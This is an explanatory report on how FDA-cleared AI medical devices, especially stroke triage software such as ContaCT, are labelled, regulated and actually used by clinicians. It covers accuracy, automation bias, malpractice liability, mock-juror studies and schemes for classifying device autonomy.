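# How clinicians are meant to use FDA-cleared AI devices, and how they use them

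## Cleared AI devices, their labels, and what trust and reliance mean

AI-enabled medical devices are programs, or machines containing them, that apply machine learning to patient data such as brain scans or heart tracings. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which devices may go on sale. Each one comes with written statements about who may use it, on which patients, and how far to rely on its output. Clinicians' actual use can differ from these statements, and researchers study it through experiments, field studies and incident reports.

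ContaCT, a program from Viz.AI, helps detect strokes. When a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness on one side, the team runs a CT angiogram, a scan in which injected contrast dye makes the brain's blood vessels visible. ContaCT receives a copy of the scan, traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye has travelled along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the program flags a suspected large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the main arteries. It then alerts a neurovascular specialist, a doctor who treats the brain's blood vessels, with a link to a preview of the images on a phone.

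According to the FDA's decision summary of February 2018, which Innolitics reproduces in its database of device clearances, the specialist should treat the alert only as a recommendation to look at the scan. The phone shows compressed images for information only, so the specialist is responsible for opening the full images on a diagnostic viewer, evaluating the patient and talking to the treating physician before making any decision about care. ContaCT should not replace a full evaluation or be "relied upon to make or confirm diagnosis". Viz.AI has since renamed the product Viz LVO, and the indications of a later version, also in the Innolitics database, contain the same restriction.

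The summary also describes four possible outcomes. When the program correctly flags a blocked vessel, the specialist joins the case sooner. When it flags a scan without a blockage, the specialist looks at the scan, disregards the alert and loses a little time, with no effect on the patient. When it sends no alert, nothing changes, whether or not a vessel is blocked, because a radiologist reads every scan as usual.

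That last step holds only if the radiologist reads the unflagged scan as promptly and carefully as in a hospital without the software. The false-alarm case likewise depends on the specialist opening the full images and not acting on the phone preview. So the safety argument rests partly on assumptions about how doctors behave, which the 2018 evidence did not test. Viz.AI ran the algorithm on 300 past scans from two US sites and compared the timing of its alerts with ordinary practice. According to an overview that Innolitics prints above the FDA's text, the company did not study doctors reading scans with and without the software, reasoning that the device has no diagnostic output. The title of a later FDA letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, indicates that the agency became concerned about how doctors use such software.

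### What makes software a medical device, and how it reaches the market

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. This general purpose, as shown by the maker's words and conduct, is called the *intended use*. For example, a program that traces blood vessels is a device if a company sells it to hospitals for spotting strokes, but not if it is meant for an anatomy course.

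The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and nearly all AI devices are in class II (moderate risk). Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, counted 1,341 of 1,357 listings in class II, 16 in class III (high risk) and none in class I.

Most AI devices reach the market through a *510(k)*, or premarket notification, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The maker does not have to show in a prospective study that the device works in the clinic, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

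ContaCT had no predicate, so it took the *De Novo* route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Makers using this route must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. A successful De Novo request also creates a new device category with its own *special controls*, which are requirements, often on testing and labelling, that apply to every later device of that type. Triage software flags a scan for earlier reading and does not diagnose. Its regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* (2025), requires results on the algorithm's accuracy and its triage effectiveness, with the statistical uncertainty of each.

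Later products of the same type can then use the 510(k) route, as the FDA explained when it announced the ContaCT decision. StrokeSENS LVO, a stroke program from Circle Neurovascular Imaging, took this route. According to the FDA's public database, the agency received the application on 20 July 2021 and found the device substantially equivalent on 14 October, less than three months later. The database also lists 18 such decisions in the category for one company, Aidoc Medical.

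*Premarket approval* is the strictest route and the usual one for class III devices. The maker must supply evidence that its own device is safe and effective, normally including clinical trials.

The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a device through premarket approval. Journalists and companies often use these words interchangeably. From here on, "cleared device" means any device the FDA has allowed onto the market by one of these three routes.

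Clearance does not mean that a device has been tested in a clinical trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's December 2025 list to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or disability. The team found the registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it will have missed trials that those pages do not mention. The true figures are probably higher, but they would have to be far higher before most of the devices had a registered trial.

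In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from the 510(k) requirement for detection, diagnosis and triage programs. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also argued that one clearance does not prove a manufacturer competent to develop its next device. The matter may not be closed, because the FDA's log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), has an entry for 16 September 2026 on a Federal Register document about exempting the same kinds of software. The title could describe either a new proposal or a formal notice of the refusal.

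### How many cleared AI devices there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA's log confirms the update's date, and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives a matching round number.

Each of the list's 1,614 entries is a regulatory decision, so a new version of an old program can appear as a separate entry. When Rowe and colleagues merged repeat listings of the same product, their 1,357 entries from January 2026 fell to 1,063. If the same proportion still holds, the current list covers about 1,260 products.

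The list also omits some devices, and the FDA has described it as not exhaustive. According to the FDA's list page, the agency finds candidates by searching public summaries for AI terms and by looking at a device's classification. This search may miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The FDA adds entries late, too. Rowe and colleagues found 1,357 entries in the first week of January 2026, but GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports a later count of 1,430 with decision dates up to the end of December 2025.

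The number of devices is growing fast by any of these counts. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, a record according to MedTech Dive. Radiology accounts for 76.5% of the records in the GigHz analysis, which is why so much of the evidence on clinicians and AI comes from people reading scans. None of these numbers measures use, since a device can be on the list for years without any hospital using it.

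### The texts that surround a device

People often speak of "the label" as if it were one document. A clinician might in fact meet six kinds of text.

| Text | What it contains | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | The general purpose of the device | Anyone; the public summary normally states it |
| Indications for use | The condition, patients, users and setting for which the FDA cleared the device | Anyone, through the FDA's database |
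| Instructions for use | The maker's manual: operating steps, warnings, limits | Customers; makers often do not publish it |
| Public summary | The indications and an outline of the testing | Anyone, on the FDA's website |
| On-screen wording | Whatever appears with the result at the moment of use | Users of the device |
| Marketing | Websites, brochures, sales presentations | Mostly anyone |

The FDA's public summaries of cleared devices are often incomplete. The ContaCT summary refers to a figure of the workflow, but the figure has been replaced with "(b) (4)", the code US agencies use for confidential commercial information they have withheld. The figure would have helped outsiders see where the alert enters the doctors' work. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 devices to its list in July 2025, it released summaries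 but left out most of what the makers had submitted.

The texts can also disagree in ways that matter. Under its indications, ContaCT should not be "relied upon to make or confirm diagnosis". In the press release on the same decision, the FDA wrote that it should not be "solely relied upon" for that purpose. A doctor who had read only the press release could reasonably treat the alert as one piece of evidence for a stroke, to weigh with the others. The indications leave no room for that. And a specialist whose phone buzzes at three in the morning has neither document to hand, only the alert. (The legal duties attached to these texts fall mainly on the maker, not on the doctor.)

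### How often the software is right

Sensitivity and specificity are two measures of accuracy for a device that answers yes or no. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The Innolitics overview reports a sensitivity of 87.8% for ContaCT (confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and a specificity of 89.6%. So in the 2018 test, ContaCT missed roughly one blocked vessel in eight and raised a false alarm on roughly one clear scan in ten.

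A doctor looking at an alert needs to know the device's *positive predictive value*, the share of its alerts that are correct. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged scans that are free of the disease. Both depend on how common the disease is among the patients scanned, so they can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

In Viz.AI's test set, about half the scans showed a blockage, and with that mix close to nine alerts in ten would be right. At a hospital where only one scan in ten shows a blockage, the same program would raise about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 scans, so an alert would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The absence of an alert would be much more reliable, since only about 12 of the roughly 818 unflagged scans would have a blockage. A specialist who had learned to expect nine correct alerts in ten would trust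 the alerts far too much at this hospital.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a clinician's belief or attitude about how dependable a device is, while *reliance* is whether the clinician acts on its output or sets it aside. People use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech, and trust and reliance often do occur together, but a clinician can have one without the other.

Suppose two neurologists cover the same hospital on alternate nights. The first thinks the stroke software is poor, but she opens every flagged scan within five minutes because hospital policy requires it. Her colleague thinks the software is excellent, but he has muted its alerts because the radiologist on duty always phones him anyway. He would score higher for trust on a questionnaire, while the hospital's records would show that only she relies on the alerts. Researchers therefore can't infer much about use from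 a survey of attitudes, or about belief from a log of clicks.

It also matters what a clinician relies on the device for. ContaCT would be pointless if nobody relied on it. Under its indications, a specialist may use an alert to choose which scan to open next but not to diagnose the patient. An alert can bring the specialist in sooner, but the absence of one is no reason to look later or less closely.

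*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's wrong output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is a wrong action taken because the device prompted it. For example, a specialist gets a false alert, glances at the phone preview and summons the team that removes clots without opening the full scan. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which the clinician misses something because the device did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and overlooks a blockage. The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, which means disregarding correct output that would have helped. For example, a specialist stops opening alerts after a week of false alarms and misses a real one.

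These terms are hard to apply because each involves a claim about what would have happened without the software. A radiologist who studies an unflagged scan with full attention and still misses the blockage has made an ordinary reading error, which the software did not cause. Similarly, the neurologist with the muted phone loses nothing by ignoring the device if the radiologist's call reaches him a minute after the alert would have. But in Viz.AI's own comparison, according to the Innolitics overview, the alert came on average about 51 minutes before the specialist would otherwise have been notified. With a delay that long, his habit is under-reliance, whatever he thinks of the software.

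## How the instructions to clinicians are written and whom they bind

The company that makes an AI device writes the first version of its indications for use. In a 510(k) application, it enters them on a short FDA form under the heading "Indications for Use (Describe)". FDA reviewers can then ask for changes, and the two sides may exchange several versions. The agency doesn't routinely publish these drafts, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the company or a reviewer wrote a given sentence. Innolitics' *Methinks CTA Stroke* reproduces a completed form from August 2025 for stroke software from a Barcelona company. In the accompanying letter, the FDA found the device substantially equivalent only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure".

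### Rules for a new type of device

ContaCT was the first device of its type, so it needed a new set of special controls. Viz.AI applied on 29 September 2017, and the FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the controls to the Code of Federal Regulations almost two years later.

That order lists five risks, including that doctors will use the alerts "for primary interpretation or as an adjunct for diagnosis", so the FDA had foreseen the misuse it later warned doctors about. The remedy for all five risks is the same set of tests and labelling information. The tests cover the algorithm's accuracy and its effect on triage, but the maker does not have to find out whether doctors diagnose from the alerts.

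The labelling must describe the intended patients, the intended users and their training, the compatible scanners, the operating steps, the test results and the situations in which the device may fail. None of these requirements covers the wording of the alert, and a manufacturer could meet them all in a manual that the specialist on call does not read.

The public summary for ContaCT does not show how well Viz.AI met the requirement on failures. Its section on warnings and limitations, as reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, only repeats sentences from the indications and names no kind of scan on which the program does badly. The unpublished manual may name some. The summary for Rapid VO, a newer stroke program from iSchemaView that the FDA (2026) cleared in July, does warn against scans with too much patient movement, metal implants, too little contrast dye or slices thicker than 1.5 mm.

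The 2020 order also limits what makers can build, because it defines triage software as software that does not point to a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. A product that added an arrow pointing at the suspected blockage would no longer fit the category, and its maker would need another route to market.

### Why the same sentences keep returning

A 510(k) device must have the same intended use as its predicate. New wording in the indications gives reviewers a reason to ask whether the use is new too, so it is safest for a company to copy the predicate's wording. Methinks named ContaCT as its predicate and kept almost all of ContaCT's text, including the odd hyphen in "in-lieu of".

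| Instruction | ContaCT, 2018 | Methinks CTA Stroke, 2025 | Rapid VO, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preview images | "for informational purposes only" | Same words | Same words |
| Looking at the scan | View "non-compressed images on a diagnostic viewer" | Same words | View "full images per the standard of care" |
| Other information | Evaluate the patient and talk to the treating physician | Same words | Use results "in conjunction with other patient information" |
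| Diagnosis | Not to be "relied upon to make or confirm diagnosis" | Same words | "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device" |

Rapid VO's indications use a second, looser family of wording, which also appears in the indications for StrokeSENS LVO and in Innolitics' entry on BriefCase, Aidoc's triage program. Unlike ContaCT's instructions, Rapid VO's don't explicitly require a specialist who receives an alert to talk to the treating physician before making decisions about care. The work is the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes more from each product's chain of predicate devices than from anything about stroke.

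Copied wording can also fit badly in its new setting. According to the FDA's file on cmTriage, which sorts mammograms, CureMetrix named ContaCT as the device's predicate. The indications in Innolitics' copy state that doctors should not use cmTriage "in lieu of full patient evaluation". That makes sense in an emergency department, where a doctor is examining someone with sudden weakness, but less sense for a radiologist reading a batch of screening mammograms, who has usually never met the patients.

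A clinician also can't judge from the strength of a caveat how often a device is wrong. Methinks reported a sensitivity of 98.2% on 336 scans, against ContaCT's 87.8%. The two companies used different scans, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but if the gap is even roughly right, the newer program misses far fewer blockages. The instruction to the specialist is nevertheless identical for both.

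The sentences that vary are easy to overlook among the copied ones. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* describes a program that searches the end of the internal carotid artery and the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, called M1. Methinks also searches the next stretch, M2, and Rapid VO adds the basilar artery at the back of the brain. A neurologist who works at three hospitals could receive near-identical alerts from three programs that search different vessels.

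### What binds the maker and what binds the clinician

The general labelling rules are in Part 801 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertisements, from what sales staff tell customers or from the product's design. Since a 2021 amendment, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in another way does not by itself establish a new intended use.

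Section 801.5 defines "adequate directions for use" as directions that a layperson could follow safely. Triage software is for prescription use only, so it is exempt from that standard if it meets the conditions of section 801.109. Its labelling must say that it may be sold only by or on the order of a licensed practitioner. The labelling must also give enough information, including hazards and precautions, for such a practitioner to use the device safely.

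When the FDA reviews a 510(k), it normally judges the device's intended use by the labelling that the company proposes. Section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency require a statement in the labelling about a use that the company left out, if it finds that people are reasonably likely to use the device in that way and that doing so could cause harm. The agency must put this finding in writing and give the company a chance to discuss it. The FDA did not order such a statement in the clearance letters for Methinks and Rapid VO. The caveats in both cases are part of the indications that the companies submitted.

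These duties fall on the company. In the Rapid VO letter, the FDA reminded iSchemaView that its labelling must be truthful and that a major change in intended use needs a new application. Selling the changed device without one would violate federal law as adulteration and misbranding. The letter also refers to a rule against presenting a 510(k) clearance as official approval, so a company that advertises a cleared device as "FDA approved" takes a legal risk.

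Clinicians have much more freedom. Under section 1006 of the same Act, the FDA may not interfere with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. When the agency warned about stroke triage software, BioWorld noted that doctors were "still at liberty" to use products outside the labelled indications. If a Viz.AI salesperson told a hospital that an absence of alerts rules out a stroke, the company would be promoting an uncleared use. A neurologist who decided on her own to rule out a stroke because there was no alert would break no FDA rule, even if the decision was unwise.

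Clinicians can use a device off-label without meaning to. Rapid CTA 360, the predicate for Rapid VO and made by the same company, searches for blockages in both large and medium-sized vessels. Rapid VO is cleared for large vessels only. A specialist who switches from Rapid CTA 360 to Rapid VO and takes the absence of an alert as reassurance about the smaller vessels is using Rapid VO outside its indications, quite possibly without knowing that the indications changed.

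### Marketing that goes further than the clearance

Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the public summaries of 119 software-heavy devices with the makers' marketing. The FDA had cleared the devices between November 2021 and March 2022. For 96 of them (81%) the two texts agreed. For another eight (7%) the marketing hinted at AI, with words such as "smart", although the summary did not mention it. The remaining 15 (13%) used the language of AI openly in their marketing, with no AI in the summary and no place on the FDA's list of AI devices. (The abstract's figure of 84% agreement counts each of the eight ambiguous devices as half a match.)

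The overall rate of agreement is inflated because neither text mentioned AI for 52 of the 96 matching devices. Without those 52, 15 of the remaining 67 devices (22%) had a clear mismatch.

However, the team checked only whether companies advertised AI that the summary left out. It did not check systematically whether they advertised uses outside the indications, though one of its examples suggests that this happens too. The summary for NovaGuide 2 describes an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain as an adjunct to standard practice, but the maker's website promised "cutting-edge AI" that could "identify brain illnesses". The claim about illnesses matters far more to a hospital buyer than the one about AI.

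A mismatch can also arise because the FDA's summaries and its list both have gaps, so a company may truthfully advertise an AI feature that its summary doesn't mention. Aphinyanaphongs said in AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* that "some AI companies exaggerate what is approved". That may well be true, but the comparison can't distinguish exaggeration from poor documentation. The sample is also old, covering five months of clearances from 2021 and 2022, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for devices cleared since.

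### Malpractice and product claims

A patient harmed during care that involved AI can sue the clinician, the hospital, the maker or all of them. In a malpractice case, the patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). American courts usually leave these questions to a lay jury, which hears experts hired by each side. The test is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances.

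Courts generally admit a device maker's instructions as evidence of proper care and let experts argue about how much weight they deserve. A clinician is therefore not negligent merely for departing from the indications, and following them is not a complete defence.

If a specialist receives a false alert from ContaCT, looks only at the phone preview and sends the patient for a needless procedure, the patient's lawyer will quote the sentence that makes notified clinicians responsible for viewing the full images. Viz.AI's lawyer will quote the same sentence if the patient sues the company. If instead the alert is correct and the specialist opens the full images, sees no blockage and dismisses the alert, she has followed the indications, but the patient's lawyer now has a record that the software found what she missed. *Radiologist burnout* reports that at some institutions the AI's findings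 stay permanently on the archived images.

Claims against the maker usually allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. For prescription devices, most states apply the "learned intermediary" rule, which requires the maker to warn the doctor rather than the patient. A clear caveat in the labelling is good evidence that the maker did so. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, but it had declined to give 510(k) devices the same broad protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Nearly all AI devices are in class II, so their makers can still face such claims, although courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a "product".

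### What mock jurors decided

Courts have issued few decisions on these questions. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of the public record or take years. Researchers have therefore turned to hypothetical cases.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One group of 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 about a radiologist who had missed a cancer in the chest. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the story. Everyone then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty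 of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
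| AI found it; jurors learn that 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI was correct than when there was no AI, a larger difference than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01). An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not reliably protect the radiologist, because chance could easily produce a six-point difference between groups of about 130. Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both cases, though much less in the cancer case.

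These error rates are realistic because they are close to ContaCT's at the hospital in the earlier example, where slightly more than half the alerts were false. In Viz.AI's own test set, only about one alert in ten was false, and a jury that heard that figure might conclude that the doctor had ignored a very reliable warning. So a hospital that wants to defend its doctors needs error rates for its own patients.

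Bernstein's team published a follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026, using the same brain bleed with 282 participants. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading, although the mistake and the harm were the same in both versions. Jurors apparently gave credit for a visible effort to form an independent opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether they would do so when the AI also misses the finding.

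A second reading takes time, so going along with the AI is a quicker way for a doctor to reduce the legal risk. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that disagreeing with the AI and being wrong will be "used against" the doctor, and that patients face extra scans and anxiety because of this pressure. The pressure also conflicts with the caveats in the indications, under which clinicians should rely on their own examination.

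All the radiologists in these stories had missed something, so jurors never judged a doctor who acted on a false alarm. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on chemotherapy. The first, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), surveyed 2,000 US adults. Legal scholars had worried that following unusual AI advice would expose doctors to lawsuits.

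Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and published the results in September 2026. Their 1,202 American participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on dosage, and rated the doctor's decision from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When it recommended a non-standard dose, accepting scored 5.16 and rejecting 5.03, too close to show a difference. A sample of 248 German physicians also judged it more reasonable to accept the standard advice than to reject it.

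In both sets of experiments, participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting AI advice that was correct or conventional. When the outcome was bad, they judged doctors who had followed unusual advice no more harshly than those who had rejected it. But the participants read a short story, whereas real jurors hear testimony for days and then deliberate. The chemotherapy program gave treatment advice, which differs from flagging a scan. None of the versions varied the device's labelling, so it is still unclear whether a jury would care that a doctor had followed or ignored the indications.

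### State laws on reviewing AI output

Some states have begun to require human review by law. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, applies most closely to the devices discussed here. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, provided that they review all records created with it to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use it. A phone alert from triage software may not count as a record, so the review requirement may not apply to it.

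Other states have regulated different uses of AI. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits AI therapy, according to an AJMC FAQ on liability (2026). California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, requires insurers to have a licensed professional, not an algorithm alone, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Neither law offers much guidance to a radiologist using a cleared device.

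Where a review law applies, a patient's lawyer could also present a breach of it as evidence of carelessness in a malpractice case. A doctor who skips a review that Texas law requires has violated a statute, while one who ignores the indications for ContaCT has not.

### A safety instruction or a transfer of blame

Many indications say in some form that the clinician remains responsible. One can read this as a safety instruction. ContaCT makes mistakes, and it analyses only the scan, without knowing when the symptoms began or what other illnesses the patient has. Someone with the full images and more information has to check its results, and the statement assigns that task to the clinician.

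The objection to this reading is that an instruction makes patients safer only if people follow it. The FDA listed diagnostic misuse as a risk and relied partly on labelling to reduce it, but did not require evidence that the labelling changes what doctors do. A specialist who is expected to cover several sites overnight may not have time to open every scan, even if the manual tells her to.

Critics can instead read the statement as a transfer of blame, in which the maker knows its product's error rate, sells the product anyway and makes the user responsible for the consequences. Legal tradition makes this easier. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that established doctrine places liability on clinicians and that opaque software makes it harder to prove what caused an error. Radiologists were split in a European Society of Radiology survey cited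 in *Radiologist burnout*: 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

But the makers can't escape liability by wording the indications this way. The indications do not bind a court, and a patient can still argue that the software was defective or the warning inadequate. The wording also prevents a company from marketing a triage program as a diagnostic one. Contracts shift the cost of errors more effectively, because a vendor and a hospital can agree privately on who pays. The FDA states in its clearance letters that it does not evaluate "contract liability warranties".

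ContaCT's instructions are more convincingly read as a safety measure than as a transfer of blame, because the specialist is trained to read the scan, the full images are available and opening them takes minutes. Such instructions look more like a transfer of blame when the clinician lacks the time, images or skill to check the output, or when the maker learns that users routinely skip the check and changes nothing. Hospitals could find out which situation they are in by logging how often specialists open the full images before acting on an alert.

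## How devices divide the work between software and clinician

Checking the software's output can take very different amounts of work. A neurologist can check a stroke alert by opening one scan, but a technician whose software has labelled every half-minute of a night's sleep has to review the whole recording. Researchers have classified devices by how much of a clinical task the software performs and by when its output reaches the clinician.

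### Stages of a decision and levels of autonomy

David Lyell and colleagues developed the broader classification in 2021, and Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* explains its main ideas. The team searched for machine-learning devices that helped clinicians with a task or decision and that the FDA had allowed onto the market by February 2020. Of 137 candidates, 59 FDA decisions covering 49 different devices met the criteria.

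The team started from a general model of the stages in which people process information. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia collects the patient's history and a chest X-ray, works out whether the X-ray shows inflammation, settles on a diagnosis and then orders treatment. Software can take over some or all of these stages, and the team recorded the latest stage each device reached.

| Stage | What the software does | Example | Devices |
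| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Cleans up or sorts raw data without interpreting it | SubtleMR, which reduces noise in MRI scans | 4 |
| Analysing information | Produces new information that falls short of an answer | icobrain, which measures the volume of brain structures | 14 |
| Selecting a decision | Gives an answer to the clinical question | DM-Density, which grades breast density on mammograms | 29 |
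| Acting | Carries out the decision | Caption Guidance, which captures a heart ultrasound once the image is good enough | 2 |

Devices that look alike can differ in whether they analyse information or make a decision. A program that measures how long part of each heartbeat lasts analyses the heart tracing, while one that reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, decides what the tracing shows. The difference matters most when the software is wrong. The Macquarie team cites research on automation in which failures harmed people's performance far more when the machine had been selecting decisions than when it had only been analysing information. People may lose their overview of a situation as the machine takes over more stages of the work.

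The team also sorted the devices into three levels of autonomy:

- **Assistive (23 devices).** The software and the clinician do overlapping work, and the clinician has the final say. In breast screening, both look for possible cancers, and the radiologist decides which of the software's marks need follow-up.
- **Autonomous information (12 devices).** The software contributes something that the clinician doesn't repeat, such as a measurement of heart rhythm, and the clinician uses it to reach a decision.
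- **Autonomous decision (14 devices).** The software's output settles a task, and someone can act on it directly. A general practitioner can refer a patient to an eye specialist because IDx-DR found diabetic eye disease, without interpreting the photographs of the retina.

Two researchers independently assigned the levels by reading each device's description and indications. Their agreement on the levels was almost perfect (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), but they agreed less closely on the stages (0.7).

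The agreement on autonomy was probably so high because the wording of the indications largely determined each device's level. The team generally classed devices as assistive if their indications limited reliance on them or stressed that the clinician makes the final decision. Nearly half of the programs that measure something had such a statement. The team classed the others as autonomous information, although they do much the same work. Companies tend to copy their predicates' wording, so two programs that measure the brain in similar ways could be assigned different levels because they have different predicates. The levels therefore describe how makers intend clinicians to use a device, and the team did not observe anyone using one.

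### Where image-reading software enters the work

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) looked only at software that helps interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products, and sorted these into five types, whose abbreviations all derive from "computer-aided detection".

| Type | When the output reaches the clinician | What the output is |
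| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage software (CADt) | Before reading | A flag on the whole scan, with no location |
| Detection aid (CADe) | During reading | Marks on suspicious places |
| Diagnosis aid (CADx) | During reading | A score or category, without marks on lesions across the scan |
| Detection and diagnosis aid (CADe/x) | During reading | Marks with a score or category |
| Autonomous device (CADa) | In place of a clinician's reading | A result for the whole examination |

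From here on, "autonomous device" means only a device whose result someone may act on without a clinician interpreting the same data. In 2023, the only application of such devices was screening for diabetic eye disease.

Triage software made up 59% of the products, and detection aids another 19%. The mix varied greatly by disease. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage software, while the 14 for breast cancer included triage software, detection aids, diagnosis aids and combined products. A radiologist who reads both head CTs and mammograms could therefore use some software that finishes running before they open the scan and some that marks the image.

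The 59% does not apply to medical AI in general. McNamara and colleagues left out two FDA product codes, which label types of device, because they cover general image processing. Those two codes are now the most common on the FDA's list. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found 305 and 161 entries under them, out of 1,614, and 86, or about 5%, under the main triage code.

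### A mammography program in both classifications

ProFound AI, from iCAD, analyses breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The X-ray unit acquires the images, and ProFound marks features that may be cancer. Each mark identifies a place as suspicious, so the software reaches the decision stage of the Macquarie classification. It doesn't act on its marks, because a patient is called back only if the radiologist agrees. ProFound is assistive because the radiologist can confirm or dismiss each mark.

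McNamara and colleagues classify devices first by timing. ProFound's makers intend radiologists to use it for *concurrent reading*, in which the output is visible while they interpret the images, so it is neither triage software nor an autonomous device. Its marks make it at least a detection aid. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* lists version 2.1 as an aid to both detection and diagnosis, which makes it the combined type, CADe/x.

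The two results are compatible, but each omits something a radiologist would want to know. "Assistive" omits the timing, since it could equally describe a program that shows its results only after the radiologist has read the images. "CADe/x" gives the timing and the kind of output, but the radiologist still has to check the indications to find out how far to rely on the program.

### Whether triage software decides anything

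Classifications of triage software seem to conflict. The Macquarie team placed BriefCase, Aidoc's triage program, at the autonomous-decision level, along with IDx-DR. But the FDA's regulation, in FindLaw's copy, treats such software only as an aid to prioritisation. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules still had that section on 25 July 2026. McNamara and colleagues note that the FDA also wrote to health care providers to remind them that stroke triage software is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

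Most of the conflict arises because the Macquarie team and the FDA are describing different tasks. The Macquarie team meant choosing which scan someone should look at first. BriefCase does this by itself, because nobody approves a flag before it appears or reviews the unflagged scans to see whether they should move up. The FDA's statements are about diagnosis, which remains entirely with the clinician.

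Calling the software an aid makes it easy to forget that the order in which scans are read can matter a great deal to patients. In its De Novo decision on ContaCT, the FDA recognised that missed blockages could delay care and that false alarms could push other cases back. A false alarm could therefore harm a patient whose scan has to wait, even if the patient it flagged comes to no harm.

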